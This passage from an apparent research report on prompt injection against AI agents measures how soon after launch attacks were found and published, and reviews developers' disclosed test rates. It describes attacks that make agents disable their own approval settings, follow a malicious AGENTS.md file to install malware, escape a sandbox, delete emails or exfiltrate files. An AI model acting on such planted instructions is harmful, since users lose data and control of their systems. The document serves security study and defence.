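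Claude Code asked the user before running most commands but allowed a few that test network connections. These commands only look up an address, but the address can contain private data, and the lookup reaches a server that the attacker can own.

Other attacks used one permission to obtain a larger one. In GitHub Copilot, planted text made the agent turn off approval requests in its own settings file, which let it run any command. Amp, another coding agent, had a similar flaw. Mindgard's backdoor in Antigravity also began with the agent editing a settings file.

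Some agents had hardly any defences. Rehberger spent $500 testing Devin, a coding agent that works by itself on a remote machine, and found no protection against injections that ran commands. He also took over OpenHands, an open-source agent of the same type, using the fake support tool that had worked on Claude computer use in October 2024.

Rehberger had first reported the flaws to the developers, and he published many of them because they were still unfixed after 90 or 120 days. Willison thought fixing most of the remaining flaws would have made the tools much less useful. For example, a developer can't simply forbid an agent to run commands if its job is to install and run software.

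These dates are a poor basis for calculating the gap between launch and publication. The order of Rehberger's posts is no evidence of which product was harder to attack, yet one he wrote about on 15 August looks two weeks more resistant than one he covered on 1 August. The August attack on ChatGPT was far from the first. For the less famous agents, the long interval before publication includes his waiting period and the time before he started examining them, when possibly nobody had looked at them seriously.

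In another case of late publication, the security company LayerX began reporting an attack on six AI browsers to their developers in October 2025, but the attack became public only in mid-2026. A count of public demonstrations at the end of 2025 would have missed this flaw, although LayerX and the developers already knew about it.

### Forged clicks and a disguised email

Researchers were still finding new ways to attack agents in 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within about ten days that July. One attack poisoned an agent's memory, the notes it keeps from one conversation to the next. Another, by Manifold Security, targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension agent.

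Claude for Chrome had nine built-in tasks that a user could start with a click. Manifold found that the extension never checked whether a person had made the click. Any other extension in the same browser could fake it with six lines of code, and Claude would then read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had switched on a mode that lets Claude act without asking, because Claude then read the data silently.

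Constantin argued that the four attacks shared one flaw. That is broadly true, since the agent used its owner's authority for somebody else, as ChatGPT did when Rehberger made one plugin trigger another. But the forged click is probably not a prompt injection, because the attacker's extension wrote nothing for the model to misread and only started a task that Anthropic had written. The forged click therefore does not give a publication gap for Claude for Chrome, and it can be fixed conventionally by checking that a click is genuine. The attacker also has to get a malicious extension into the victim's browser, which is harder than sending an email.

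TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how an email could be used to attack Manus, a general-purpose agent that users can connect to Gmail. Researchers at Salt Labs first sent an email with a hidden instruction, and Manus flagged it as malicious and told the user. But the researchers noticed that Manus had begun to carry out the instruction before a safety check interrupted it, so an attack that the check missed might get through.

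They tried several disguises and succeeded with JavaScript written in an obscure style that uses only a handful of different characters. Manus apparently set out to decode the text so that it could read it. Decoding it ran the program inside on the server where Manus was working. Manus warned the user only after the code had run.

Salt Labs' program did nothing harmful, so the test showed that an email could run code, but not what an intruder could then have stolen. The researchers reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays for such reports, and said that the attack no longer works. TechRadar doesn't give dates for the launch of the Gmail connection or the private report, so the time between them can't be calculated from its account. The case shows that a single connection can add to the risk. TechRadar cites a 2026 survey report from Menlo in which 36% of consumers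 had given agents access to their email and 20% to their financial accounts.

### A file in the Downloads folder

All these demonstrations came from researchers, who generally used test accounts, harmless programs or their own data. There is much less evidence that criminals use the same methods. One of the clearest reports came in October 2026, when the company Forever Security said it had found an attack on a customer's computer (TechRadar, *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*).

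The attack used a file named AGENTS.md. Many coding agents look for this file in their working folder and treat its contents as standing instructions, much as Antigravity treats a project's rules. Forever found one in the customer's Downloads folder, written to look like ordinary engineering notes. It contained instructions to install malware and steal session tokens, which keep a user logged in to a service. The malware was a package named function-color, which dated from a separate criminal campaign two years earlier and had gone unnoticed since.

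The old package is good evidence that the file was a real attack, because a researcher testing an idea would be unlikely to use working malware from an unrelated campaign on a stranger's computer. Forever could not determine how the file had reached the folder. It assumed that the customer's browser had downloaded the file from a compromised website, which is plausible because browsers can save some kinds of file without asking. The company says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, but it is unclear how far the customer's agent had followed the instructions.

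Forever then reproduced the attack in its own tests on both Codex and Claude Code. This supports the claim that the method is practical, but because the researchers placed the file themselves, the tests do not confirm how criminals would deliver it. The public evidence comes from one computer, examined by one company that sells protection. It includes no estimate of how many other people received such a file, and victims of a quiet theft through an agent might have no reason to suspect the agent.

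No one can calculate the gap from launch to first criminal use from this report either, because its date is only when somebody noticed. The file could have been in the folder for some time, and other attackers may have succeeded earlier without anyone finding out. The time since researchers made the idea public can be calculated. Rehberger showed planted text stealing email through ChatGPT in May 2023, more than three years before Forever's report.

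Forever does not expect OpenAI or Anthropic to patch anything, since an agent that reads AGENTS.md is working as designed. It advises users not to start an agent in the Downloads folder, and to check any instruction file written by someone else before an agent reads it.

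## What developers tested before launch and what they disclosed

Most developers knew about prompt injection before they released these agents. OpenAI's red teamers had used it against ChatGPT plugins before March 2023, and Perplexity hired auditors to try it on Comet. Outsiders still often found a working attack within days of launch. The developer may never have tested for the flaw, may have found it and released the product with a warning, or may have had good test results because the test attacks did not resemble real ones. System cards, which describe a model's risks and test results, help show which explanation applies, as do launch posts and later warnings.

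### Computer use and Operator

Anthropic released computer use on 22 October 2024 with an updated model card, and Willison (2024) quoted its passage on prompt injection the next day. Anthropic wrote that it had built internal sets of injection attacks and trained its upgraded models on adversarial interactions. It did not report how many attacks it used or how often they succeeded before or after the training. For computer use, it advised developers to use a dedicated virtual machine, limit access to sensitive data, allow only the internet domains a task requires, and keep a person involved in sensitive tasks.

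Anthropic defined prompt injection in that passage as an attack by a malicious user, and it reported that the models had become better at recognising adversarial prompts from users. That is direct injection, whereas Martin's PDF and Rehberger's web page were indirect injections. Anthropic had evidently considered indirect injection too, because restricting the sites an agent can visit would do little against a malicious user. But it did not say there whether any test attack came through a web page or a document.

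OpenAI disclosed much more about Operator on its launch day, 23 January 2025. Its staff first attacked a version without safeguards. The company then added safeguards and asked external red teamers in twenty countries to get around them. To avoid real harm, the testers sometimes used mock websites, databases and emails, and OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might not capture the worst real-world risks.

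For its main test, OpenAI collected 31 scenarios in which an injection had worked on an older version of the model. Without safeguards, the model was susceptible 62% of the time. Adding instructions to the prompt reduced the rate to 47%, and the final model's rate was 23%. No whole number out of 31 gives 47%, so OpenAI presumably ran each scenario more than once. It reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning. The monitor, a second model that watched for suspicious content, caught it.

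OpenAI separately tested the monitor on 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions, and it caught all but one. It also wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300, which can still interrupt people fairly often because the agent looks at a new screen after every step. As evidence that it could update the monitor quickly, OpenAI said it had raised the catch rate from 79% to 99% in a day after one red-teaming session produced new attacks. The 79% rate is probably the better guide to how the monitor would handle new attacks before an update.

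OpenAI did not publish a success rate for new attacks against the whole product, with the model, the monitor and the confirmation requests working together. It said it expected attackers to come up with new injections. Rehberger privately reported one to OpenAI about four days after the launch, and his post about it was public by 17 February. In a test of 607 tasks, Operator had asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it, but Rehberger's attack only needed it to type into a text box, which apparently did not require confirmation.

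In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to its newer o3 model and reran the same test. Susceptibility fell from 23% to 20%, and OpenAI left the monitor unchanged. Because the test was the same, it could not have included Rehberger's attack, which had been public since February.

### Tests of Comet, ChatGPT agent and Claude for Chrome

Trail of Bits audited Comet in April 2025, about three months before Perplexity launched it on 9 July. The auditors used four techniques to build five attacks, each of which sent the contents of a user's Gmail to the auditors' server when the user asked for a summary of a page. One technique disguised the injection as advice on how to summarise the page, another disguised it as a security check, and the other two imitated messages from the system or from the user. In several attacks, the agent opened an address that looked like part of the page but redirected to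 Gmail, so it copied the mail as if it were page content.

One fake warning contained accidental spelling mistakes, and the attack worked. When the auditors corrected the mistakes, the agent recognised the warning as a fraud and ignored it. Testing only the corrected version would have shown a successful defence.

Trail of Bits did not say how many attempts the auditors made, how often each attack worked, or whether they tested Comet again after Perplexity's repairs. One of its recommendations for any team building such a product is to treat the user's requests, the system's instructions and outside content as having different levels of trust. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib reported that on 25 July Comet was still passing page text to its model without separating it from the user's request. If Perplexity had received the same advice in April, it had not fully followed it.

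OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July and grouped its prompt injection tests by type of attack. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the share of attacks that the model resisted. The table shows the attack success rate, which is 100% minus that share.

| Type of attack | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 | Operator with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially generated attacks on web pages, text browser | 0.5% | not given | not given |
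| Irrelevant instructions from red teaming, visual browser | 5% | 11% | 18% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 22% | 20% | 25% |
| Theft of data the agent first has to fetch, visual browser | 33% | 25% | 42% |

The model almost never failed the test in the first row, but it failed one time in three in the last row, which covers the type of attack that Rehberger had used on Operator. ChatGPT agent also did worse than Operator with o3 in both theft tests, although it had more tools. OpenAI did not give the number of test cases, so the difference between 22% and 20% may be due to chance.

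These results cover the model alone, without the monitors, filters and confirmation requests around it. OpenAI published no figure for the complete product. Several cybersecurity organisations also attacked the agent before release, but OpenAI withheld the details to avoid helping attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the wording of attacks, but a weaker one for withholding how many the testers tried or how many worked, especially as OpenAI had already shown which category was weakest. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent and limited the agent's terminal to downloading images and certain datasets, two safeguards that didn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

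On 25 August 2025, Anthropic began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, later renamed Claude in Chrome, with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. It kept the product from most other customers because of the rate at which attacks succeeded in its tests, which it published. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* describes a test of 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, in which 23.6% of attacks succeeded without the new safeguards and 11.2% succeeded with them. In one successful attack, an email claimed that the company's security team wanted messages deleted, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Anthropic ran these tests in a mode in which Claude acts without confirmation, so users who kept confirmations on had some further protection.

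Anthropic also tested four types of browser-specific attack, such as instructions in a tab's title or in hidden form fields. Its safeguards reduced the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic did not say how many cases it tested, and it admitted that internal tests can't reproduce how people browse in the real world. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November, which counts as its launch because Anthropic had chosen all earlier users. Customers on the other paid plans got it on 18 December.

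### Warnings for Atlas and Antigravity

OpenAI gave less information about Atlas in October than it had about ChatGPT agent in July. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) reports that the launch post mostly referred readers to the July system card. But that card covered an agent that ran in a cloud browser and lacked Atlas's access to the accounts open on the user's computer.

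Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, posted a longer statement on 22 October, the day after the launch. He said that OpenAI had done extensive red teaming, used new training methods that reward the model for ignoring malicious instructions, and added overlapping safeguards. He did not give the number of attacks or their success rate. He also called prompt injection an unsolved problem and advised people to use the agent while logged in only for narrow tasks on sites they trust.

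Stuckey also mentioned watch mode. When Willison tried it on GitHub and an online bank, Atlas kept going on both sites after he switched to another application, instead of pausing. One person's quick trial doesn't show that the mode never worked, but it does show why describing a safeguard can't replace publishing test results.

OpenAI published more detail on 22 December, 62 days after the launch, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). It describes an automated attacker, a language model trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to write injections. The attacker sends an injection to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it and returns everything the agent did, including its private reasoning. The attacker then revises the injection and can repeat this several times before settling on a final version. Outside attackers can't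 see the agent's reasoning, which gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage.

In the example OpenAI published, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI said the automated attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. The company trained a new version of the model against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. Atlas had therefore been open for some weeks to attacks that OpenAI's human testers had missed. OpenAI did not publish how many attacks the automated attacker found or how often they worked before and after the new training.

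OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, doubted that better testing could change much. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes him as saying that red teaming can catch obvious failures but does not settle whose instructions an agent should follow.

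Perplexity also described injection as unsolved on 22 October, in a company post quoted in PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. It later published a detector, BrowseSafe, and a test set of realistic web pages with messy layouts, comments and hidden elements. *How BrowseSafe Detects Prompt Injection Threats in AI Browser Agents* reports an F1 score of about 0.91. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and if the two were equal, BrowseSafe would miss about 9 attacks in 100. Perplexity therefore recommends it as one of several defences.

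For Antigravity, Google instead published a list of known issues. According to Willison (2025), it included data theft and code execution through injections that reach the browser agent. Google said it was working on fixes, and researchers who reported these problems could not earn a reward. The list did not include any test results. PromptArmor described Google's approach to the risks as a disclaimer.

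According to Embrace The Red, Google began to document the issues publicly after researchers started reporting them on 18 November, the day of the launch. If so, the list doesn't show that Google had found the flaws beforehand. It is unclear whether anyone responsible for Antigravity at Google had read Rehberger's May reports to Windsurf.

### Figures from 2026

OpenAI now reports direct and indirect prompt injection separately. On 3 August 2026 it added injection results to the system card for its GPT-5.6 models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed into the chat succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against the model called Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Indirect attacks, which matter most for agents, thus succeeded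 about 60 to 75 times as often as direct ones.

Anthropic gives a much lower figure for Claude for Chrome. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says that with Claude Opus 4.8, fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeeded in an internal test that combines techniques known to be effective. This figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 3.77%, because the companies used different attacks and Anthropic tested the product's current configuration, including its safeguards. The drop from the 11.2% of August 2025 doesn't measure progress either, unless the new test includes the 123 cases. The figure is also weak evidence about attacks that use no injection, such as Manifold's forged click.

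Both companies reported attack success rates per attempt. VentureBeat noted that the rate can be much higher when an attacker persists. The testing company Promptfoo got past GPT-5.2's safety rules in 4.3% of single attempts but 78.5% of longer conversations, and OpenAI's system card had no equivalent measure. Those were jailbreaks, so the figures do not carry over to prompt injection, but in jailbreaking too, a low single-attempt rate was a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

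### Which explanation fits which product

Most of the documents suggest that developers released products with a warning. Anthropic told developers to isolate computer use, OpenAI expected new attacks on Operator, and Stuckey called the problem unsolved while people were already demonstrating it on Atlas. Google warned Antigravity's users about data theft on screen. However, most of these warnings described a whole class of attacks rather than a specific one, such as a Reddit comment that can make Comet read a login code from Gmail and post it. The system card for ChatGPT agent was more specific, showing that one in three attempts to fetch and steal data got past the model. Anthropic's 11.2% figure was also specific, but the company told 1,000 testers about it before opening the product to everyone on a paid plan.

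Unrealistic tests are a better explanation for Operator and Comet. OpenAI measured Operator against attacks it had already seen and trained the product to resist, while Rehberger looked for a step that the confirmation rules did not cover. Perplexity said it had closed the gaps Trail of Bits found, but Chaikin exploited a similar one 16 days after launch. OpenAI's December post also supports this explanation for Atlas, because the company's automated attacker found strategies that human testers had not tried.

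OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes another example, an email attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email presented the theft of an employee's details as a routine compliance step. The attack worked in 50% of tests when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new-employee process. In the July card, the model had resisted 99.5% of artificially generated attacks on web pages. The email test was more realistic, but the researchers' request also led ChatGPT straight to the planted email. A real attacker would also choose an email that suits what the target is likely to ask, however.

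The hardest explanation to establish is that a developer never tested for a flaw, because companies rarely list what they did not test. The most likely example is the malformed web address that made Atlas treat a stranger's text as the user's request. The product described in the July card did not have Atlas's combined box for addresses and tasks, and neither that card nor Stuckey's statement mentions such an attack. The same explanation is possible for Antigravity because Google published its list late. In both cases the only evidence is that the companies published nothing about such tests, and they may have run some without disclosing them.

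### How a 1% failure rate leads to a quick demonstration

A developer might reasonably be pleased if only 1% of test attacks succeed. But a researcher can try again after each failure, and needs only one success to publish. If every attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. If researchers worldwide made a total of 100 serious attempts a day on a newly released agent, they would reach those counts by the end of the first and third days.

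The next table applies the formula to the developers' published rates. The last two columns give the number of attempts needed for a 50% and a 95% chance of a success.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts for 50% | Attempts for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, theft of data it has to fetch, model only | 33% | 2 | 8 |
| Operator, older attacks, model only | 23% | 3 | 12 |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 11.2% | 6 | 26 |
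| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks | 3.77% | 19 | 78 |
| A rate of 1%, for comparison | 1% | 69 | 299 |
| Claude for Chrome with Opus 4.8 | 0.08% | 867 | 3,744 |

At Anthropic's latest attack success rate of 0.08%, someone making 100 attempts a day would need nearly nine days to reach a 50% chance of a demonstration, and more than five weeks to reach 95%. The low rate would help less against a criminal who sends the same email to many people. If 100,000 agents read it, about 80 attacks would still succeed. This is why Willison regards blocking 99% of attacks as a failing grade in security.

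Real attempts are not independent, however. Someone who sends the same injection 300 times is mostly repeating one experiment. If one of 100 attacks succeeds in a test, a system card would report a 1% success rate whether each attack has a 1% chance on every try or one attack always works and the other 99 never do. In the first case, repeating any of the attacks will eventually work. In the second, repeating one of the 99 never will, but a researcher who tries all 100 is certain to succeed.

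Later attempts can also be more likely to succeed because researchers learn from each failure. When Claude refused to download Rehberger's program, for example, he rewrote the page as a simple support message. Researchers also look for weak points, while a published rate averages over strong and weak ones. However, a developer that spots an attack can block it before the next attempt.

*AutoPI*, a November 2026 paper on automated red teaming, shows how much test results depend on the choice of attack technique. In 60% of the test scenarios, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an attacker that adapted its injections over up to 150 attempts. When the researchers restricted the attacker to one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in 36%. The unrestricted attacker could also have used this technique, but did not use it enough to find those weaknesses. The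 paper concludes that a general search does not exhaust any one technique, and that an average success rate cannot reveal a weakness to a technique the test leaves out.

In another result from that month, the formula overestimated the attacker's chances. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, trained small open models to resist injection and then let attackers rewrite their injections about 250 times per task. The attackers succeeded on between 0% and 10% of tasks, depending on the model. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, ready-made attacks had succeeded in just under 0.5% of attempts on average. At that rate, the formula predicts that 250 independent attempts would break about 71% of tasks. The models evidently resisted on most tasks however often the attacker tried, but the attacking model was also small, and a stronger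 one might have done better.

### More training attacks and a weaker defence

Developers such as OpenAI train their agents on the attacks their red teams find, so that the agents learn to ignore them. A study by He and colleagues found that a red team that finds more attacks does not always produce a safer agent.

The researchers compared two published red-teaming programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which use reinforcement learning to train a model to write injections. Both attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% of the tasks and collected 4,282 successful attacks, while PISmith succeeded on 68.75% and collected 7,132. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three kinds of attack that neither copy had been trained on.

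They recorded the highest success rate among the three attacks, which was 27.5% for the copy trained on the smaller collection and 47.5% for the copy trained on the larger one. They repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama-8B, and with a second training method, in which the model learns to copy correct answers.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
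|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, copying correct answers | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct answers | 15.0% | 12.5% |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four cases, but only the first difference is large, at 19 hijacked tasks out of 40 against 11. The others are one or two tasks, and for Llama-8B the two collections of attacks were nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the percentages don't estimate how often an ordinary user would be at risk.

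He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to repetition. Once a red-teaming program finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it is rewarded for reusing the trick on other tasks. Both programs have a mechanism to encourage variety, but it responds to differences in wording, which a program can produce by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of versions of the same trick may learn to resist that trick and little else.

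To test this, the researchers used a language model to sort the successful attacks by strategy. The model also graded, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies collected so far explained attacks from another source. RL-Hammer's score for attacks on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's score stopped improving early or drifted down. When the researchers rewarded their own program for finding new strategies, its score reached about 0.60. They have not checked the grader against human judgement, and they do not claim that repetition is the only cause.

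The experiment changed both the red-teaming program and the number of attacks, so it does not prove that extra attacks alone do harm. *AutoPI* cites a more direct case, in which an unfamiliar family of attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%, after researchers added attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training.

OpenAI appears to be aware of the problem, since it requires its automated red teamer to vary its style of attack, according to *AutoPI*. It has not published how many distinct strategies the red teamer found for Atlas. Help Net Security suggests that buyers ask for that number, the result against an attacker allowed hundreds of attempts, and how often the protected agent still completes its task. None of the launch documents for Operator, ChatGPT agent, Claude for Chrome or Atlas gives all three. Anthropic came closest to giving the number of strategies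 with its 29 attack scenarios for Claude for Chrome, though several scenarios can rely on the same strategy.

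## Whether the gap has narrowed or widened

The gap has not narrowed steadily. The first public indirect injection on Bing Chat came 22 days after its 2023 launch, and the first on Atlas came on launch day in 2025. But the first on Comet, which Perplexity launched three months before Atlas, came after 42 days. The gaps for two launches in early 2026 differed by almost as much as those for Comet and Atlas, although the same security company attacked both products.

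### Two days for one agent, forty-two for another

In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work that reads files in folders the user connects. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days later, describes an attack in which a user connects a folder of confidential property documents and then uploads a Word file found online. The file is presented as a "skill", a set of instructions for a particular kind of task, but contains an injection hidden in tiny white type. Cowork follows the injection and uploads the largest available file to the attacker's Anthropic account without having to ask the user. Anthropic had blocked Cowork from reaching almost all outside addresses, but not Anthropic's own service.

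PromptArmor published without waiting for a fix because Anthropic already knew of the weakness. Rehberger had reported it in the ordinary Claude chat before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it. PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It also got Claude Opus 4.5, which it called more resistant, to leak customer records by the same route after reading a planted integration guide. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) linked to the post on 14 January, so the launch was on about 12 January and the publication gap is 2 days.

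On 2 February 2026, the data storage and analytics company Snowflake released Cortex Code, a terminal coding agent that can query the customer's databases. According to *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware*, PromptArmor found a flaw two days after the release and reported it on 5 February. As in Tracebit's attack on Gemini CLI, the injection was in the README of a stranger's project, and the agent checked only part of the command it was about to run. Cortex Code then ran a program from the attacker's server outside its sandbox without asking the user, and the program used the victim's saved login to copy the database tables and delete them.

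The attack worked about half the time. In one run, Cortex Code passed the job down through two helper agents and lost information on the way back. It ended by warning the user not to run a command that one of the helpers had already run.

Snowflake shipped a fix on 28 February and published jointly with PromptArmor on 16 March. PromptArmor took about two days to break each product, but it published one attack immediately and the Snowflake attack after nearly six weeks.

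### The combined record

The next table adds these two products to the nine from earlier years. Bing Chat's direct injection has a separate row, which does not count toward the medians. The last column gives the worst result a researcher has shown and how many days after launch it became public.

| Product | Launch | Type and channel of first demonstration | Discovery gap | Publication gap | Worst result shown (day) |
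|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 7 February 2023 | Direct, typed by the user | 1 | at most 2 | Hidden instructions revealed (2) |
| Bing Chat | 7 February 2023 | Indirect, web page | not known | at most 22 | Conversation sent to an attacker (128 or later) |
| ChatGPT plugins | 12 May 2023 | Indirect, video transcript | not known | at most 3 | Email stolen (7) |
| Claude computer use | 22 October 2024 | Indirect, PDF | at most 2 | 2 | File system deleted (2), computer under remote control (3) |
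| Operator | 23 January 2025 | Indirect, GitHub issue | about 4 | 25 | Private account details stolen (25) |
| Gemini CLI | 25 June 2025 | Indirect, README file | 2 | at most 33 | Commands run, passwords and keys exposed (33) |
| Comet | 9 July 2025 | Indirect, Reddit comment | 16 | 42 | Login code stolen (42) |
| Notion 3.0 | 18 September 2025 | Indirect, PDF | not known | at most 1 | Client list stolen (1) |
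| Atlas | 21 October 2025 | Indirect, Google Docs document | 0 | 0 | Phishing sent to all of a user's contacts (undated) |
| Antigravity | 18 November 2025 | Indirect, web page | 0 | at most 7 | Commands run on the user's computer (7) |
| Claude Cowork | 12 January 2026 | Indirect, Word document | at most 2 | 2 | Files stolen (2) |
| Cortex Code | 2 February 2026 | Indirect, README file | 2 | 42 | Malware run, database copied and deleted (42) |

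Two dates are slightly less certain than the others. The date of the Atlas demonstration comes from news reports, including Dataconomy's, and Cowork's launch date comes from PromptArmor's statement that Anthropic had released it two days earlier. Either could be off by a day, which would shift some of the medians below by at most a day.

The median publication gap across the eleven products is 7 days, and the median discovery gap is 2. By period, the medians are:

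| Launched | Products | Median discovery gap | Median publication gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | not known | 12.5 |
| October 2024 to January 2025 | 2 | 3 | 13.5 |
| June to November 2025 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| January to February 2026 | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| All | 11 | 2 | 7 |

Three of the four rows are weak because each covers only two products, so the median is simply their average. Discovery gaps are known for only eight products. Because a flaw can't be published before it is found, the missing gaps are at most 1 day for Notion, 3 for plugins and 22 for Bing Chat. Using these maximums for the missing values leaves the overall median at 2 days.

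Publication gaps rise and fall from one period to the next. Discovery gaps have stayed at a few days since October 2024, and only Comet's was longer than about four days.

### Three other ways to count

A trend in so few numbers could easily come from the choice of dates. Splitting the products into two larger groups helps test this. The four launched up to January 2025 have a median publication gap of 12.5 days, and the seven launched from June 2025 on have a median of 7 days, so the gap has narrowed on the standard count.

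| Way of counting | First four products | Last seven products | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Plugins counted from OpenAI's announcement | 23.5 | 7 | 22 |
| Bing Chat counted by direct injection | 2.5 | 7 | 3 |
| Only theft of data or running of code | 16 | 20 | 16 |

Counting from their announcement on 23 March 2023 gives plugins a gap of 53 days, which makes the early gaps look longer and the narrowing much steeper. Changing this one date also raises the overall median from 7 days to 22.

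If Liu's extraction of Bing Chat's hidden instructions by direct injection counts as a demonstration, Bing Chat's gap is 2 days. The early median then falls to 2.5 days, and the gap appears to have widened.

Counting only demonstrations that stole data or ran code excludes cases such as the genie's jokes and the words that replaced a summary in Atlas. The gap for plugins rises from 3 days to 7. Bing Chat's rises from 22 days to at least 128, because Greshake's version depended on the user typing in the data and Rehberger's became public only after Microsoft's fix. Atlas drops out, since no dated demonstration in its first week stole data or ran code. The median gap again appears to widen, from 16 days to 20. Leaving Bing Chat at 22 days would lower the early median to 14.5, and the gap would still appear to widen.

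Two of the four counts therefore show narrowing and the other two widening. Leaving out Bing Chat also reverses the standard result, because the median of the remaining three early products is 3 days. The medians by calendar year are 12.5 days for 2023, 2 for 2024, 16 for 2025 and 22 for 2026. They rise each year after 2024, but the 2024 figure comes from a single product.

The publication gap shows no trend once these changes are taken into account. The discovery gap has been short throughout the period for which it is known, and its median of 2 days leaves almost no room to narrow. If researchers became twice as fast, the median would fall by one day, and many of the dates could be off by that much. A large increase would be easier to detect.

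### What the finder does after finding the flaw

The four finders who told the developer first and published after a fix, or an apparent fix, had the four longest publication gaps. They were Rehberger with Operator, Tracebit with Gemini CLI, Brave with Comet and PromptArmor with Cortex Code. Their gaps range from 25 to 42 days, with a median of 37.5. The gaps for the other seven products range from 0 to 22 days, with a median of 2.

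The finders who waited to publish took between 2 and 16 days to find the flaws. Their four publication gaps total 142 days, about 117 of them after the developer had received the report.

The median for the last seven products depends heavily on whether PromptArmor waited for a fix before publishing its two attacks, although the agents would have been equally easy to attack either way. If it had published the flaw in Snowflake's Cortex Code after two days, as it did with Cowork, the median would be 2 days. If Anthropic had instead promised to repair Cowork, and PromptArmor had waited as long as it did for Snowflake, the median would be 33 days.

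Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software seem to wait for a fix more often. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) cites a 2024 study that coded the history of 312 flaws in Java software by hand and found that a fix came before disclosure in about 86% of cases. The same was true for 4 of the 11 agents. The Java researchers warned that their results might not apply elsewhere, and eleven products are a very small comparison group, but the difference is plausible. A Java library's maintainers can usually repair the faulty code, but a researcher who reports an injection may be told that the developer already knows about it, as Google told Swanda, and then has no fix to wait for.

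Google closed Mindgard's report on Antigravity by pointing to its list of known issues. A few days later, Mindgard noticed that Google had reworded the list to cover more routes for data theft. Mindgard still thought that its own finding, a backdoor, fell outside the list. Google does not pay for flaws on the list, and a researcher who expects neither a payment nor a fix has less reason to keep a flaw private.

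### Products that nobody has broken in public

The table includes only products that somebody attacked successfully, with a published result and dates that others can check. It omits agents that resisted every attack and agents that nobody attacked.

Famous products attract more testers, and the eleven all come from well-known companies: Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity, Notion and Snowflake. Most of them launched with wide press coverage. The less famous agents that Rehberger examined in August 2025 had often been available for some time. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that most research has looked at open-source agent frameworks rather than proprietary systems. Its two tests of proprietary systems in 2025 found weak protection against injection and too much reliance on users to review what the agent does. Agents that companies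 build for internal use may have the same problems, but outsiders cannot test them.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people test a new agent in its first weeks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) draws on a large public competition, but its entrants may not be the people who try out new products on launch day. The published attacks suggest that a few teams do much of the testing. Rehberger or PromptArmor demonstrated attacks on at least seven of the eleven products, though theirs were not always the first. PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence* also lists attacks on Slack AI, Writer.com, Hugging Face's chat service and IBM's coding agent Bob. If one of these teams is away or busy with a large client, a new agent's gap could lengthen for that reason alone.

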